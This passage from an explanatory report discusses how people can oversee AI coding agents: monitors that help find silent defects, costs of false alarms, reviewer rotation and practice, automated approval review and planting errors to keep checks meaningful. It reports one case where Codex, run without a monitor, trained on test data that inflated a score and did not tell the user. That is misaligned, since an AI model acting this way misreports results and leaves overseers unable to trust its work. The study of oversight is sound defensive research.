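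Sorting helped monitors find silent defects more than it helped them explain what was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.56 for locating the altered code, but only from 0.41 to 0.44 for explaining the change. Such a monitor could still be useful, because people are sometimes good at working out what is wrong. Participants in the programming experiment usually recognised a defect once they had evidence of it. However, a suspicious line of code is less obvious evidence than a bill with the wrong total.

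Monitors also do worse on long records, where people need the most help. Sun and colleagues divided the real sessions into thirds by length for three of the models. With the unsorted record, these models cited correct evidence in 67 percent of sessions in the shortest third and 42 percent in the longest. Sorting the record improved the average in all three groups.

Sun and colleagues then added their monitor to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, the agent had trained a model on examples taken from the data meant for testing it, which inflated the model's score. Codex didn't tell the user about the problem when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor it disclosed the problem and discarded the apparent improvement. The other four cases also went better with the monitor, but five examples are too few to show how often it would help.

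The study tested monitors and not the people who would use them, so it doesn't show whether overseers would catch more errors. The answer will depend partly on false alarms. If a monitor raises five concerns about each task, of which only one matters, and each takes five minutes to investigate, the user spends 25 minutes for every useful warning. That would be well worth it for a payment system but probably not for a prototype.

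### Breaks, rotation and practice

The European Union limits airport officers to 20 minutes of X-ray screening at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that little is known about how officers' performance changes over time. A newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes one study that used planted images. When the workload was high, officers began to detect fewer threats after ten minutes. Detection fell by 2 percent at first and then more quickly. The newsletter also says that breaks improve performance in various attention tasks.

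Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks and rotation for people who oversee agents, but they don't test either. Rotation is easier at an airport, where each bag is a separate case and an officer can leave the X-ray screen for another position at the checkpoint. Someone who takes over halfway through a large code change first has to learn what the change is for. Rotating people between whole projects may be better. It would also bring in new reviewers, who might notice more, as new restaurant inspectors did in Florida.

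They also propose that people regularly do some of the work without AI, so that they keep the skills they need to judge it. This could take a lot of time. If an agent turns a four-hour task into an hour of review, doing one such task by hand each week takes three extra hours. Nobody knows how much practice would be enough, but skill does seem to help. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did.

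More direct evidence supports practice at checking than practice at doing the work by hand. Jain's raters appear to have improved by checking sentences, and students in the spacecraft experiments checked more after training in which the automation had failed. But those students became more careful mainly about the function that had failed. Similarly, the letter-search students improved only at finding the kinds of letter they had seen planted.

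### Matching remedies to causes

Automated review is the best-supported remedy for too many approval requests. It removes most of them with few drawbacks and doesn't depend on people staying alert. Rules that users write in advance work less well, because people in Yan's study mostly chose to be asked and then approved the request. Users also need to spend the time that automated review saves on something useful. A programmer who no longer sees 700 requests could spend ten minutes on the agent's plan and half an hour testing the result, and would probably catch more errors that matter.

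To find silent defects, reviewers most need a specific idea of what could be wrong. They might get one from a monitor, a list of requirements or a colleague who knows the subject. None of the studies here shows which works best for people reviewing an agent's code. An organisation could test this by planting defects in practice reviews, similar to ones that have reached its customers, and comparing how many defects reviewers find with and without each kind of help.

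Planting errors suits rare errors of a known kind, provided the planted ones are varied and realistic. Nobody can plant an error they haven't thought of, so for unforeseen errors it may be more effective to limit the damage, for instance by keeping backups and denying the agent access to live data. These precautions lower L, so they help even if the overseer notices nothing.

Planted errors might also help when checking rarely seems worthwhile. If three in every 100 actions contain a planted error, someone who judges the value of checking by their last nine checks has about a 24 percent chance of having seen one. If only one action in 500 contains an error, the chance of having seen an error is less than 2 percent. Planting also lets managers recognise careful work that finds no real errors, which auditors' superiors often fail to reward. A bonus for every check, like the one that increased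 checking in the experiments by Roth and colleagues, would also reward people who click without reading. A bonus for catching planted errors would reward detection, but reviewers might then learn to recognise the planted ones, as some airport officers have.
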